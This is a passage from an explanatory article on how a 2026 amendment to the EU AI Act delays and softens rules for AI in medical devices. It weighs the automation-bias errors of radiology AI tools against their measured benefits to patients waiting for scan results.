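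A 2026 amendment delayed the start of these rules for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cooley. One reason was that the technical standards for showing compliance were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and that the first standard appeared only that month.

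The amendment also softened hospitals' separate, existing duty to ensure that staff know enough about AI. Authorities must now help organisations develop that knowledge, and Cooley expects individual organisations to have less to prove. Beger and colleagues note that the duty to train the people who oversee high-risk tools remains.

Some tools may stay outside the new rules for longer. Cooley explains that a model on the market before the deadline can generally stay on sale without new obligations unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030, which may affect public hospitals. A hospital signing a contract now could avoid this uncertainty by asking the vendor for usable logs and performance data from the start.

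### Harm from waiting

Stricter oversight can also harm patients, because the people who would monitor the tools are often the ones who read the scans. Many patients in England already wait more than a month for their results. If a department delays a useful tool for a year while looking for money to monitor it, some patients will wait longer or have a finding missed.

Several of the studies that found automation bias also found large benefits from AI. The least experienced radiologists in the aneurysm study found 69% of aneurysms on their own and all of them with AI. In Rainey's experiment, radiographers' accuracy on X-rays with an abnormality rose from 68% to 85% after they saw the AI's diagnosis, even though the AI performed poorly. Beger and colleagues cite a UK breast screening trial in which replacing the second reader with AI reduced human reading by 46% with equivalent performance.

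An AI tool can cause errors and still make care safer. Suppose clinicians working alone miss 100 of 1,000 fractures. With AI, they find 60 of those 100 but miss 10 others they would have found alone, because they trusted a wrong result. Total misses fall from 100 to 50. Refusing the tool because of the 10 new errors would leave 50 more patients with a missed fracture.

The case for adopting AI quickly is strongest where patients would otherwise wait days for an expert reading, and where a radiologist will still check the image later. The case for removing that check is much weaker, because errors would have more serious consequences and the hospital would lose its best means of finding them. Hospitals can also start with inexpensive precautions, such as comparing a month of AI results with the radiologists' reports, asking staff to look at the image before the AI result, and naming one person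 who can switch the tool off.
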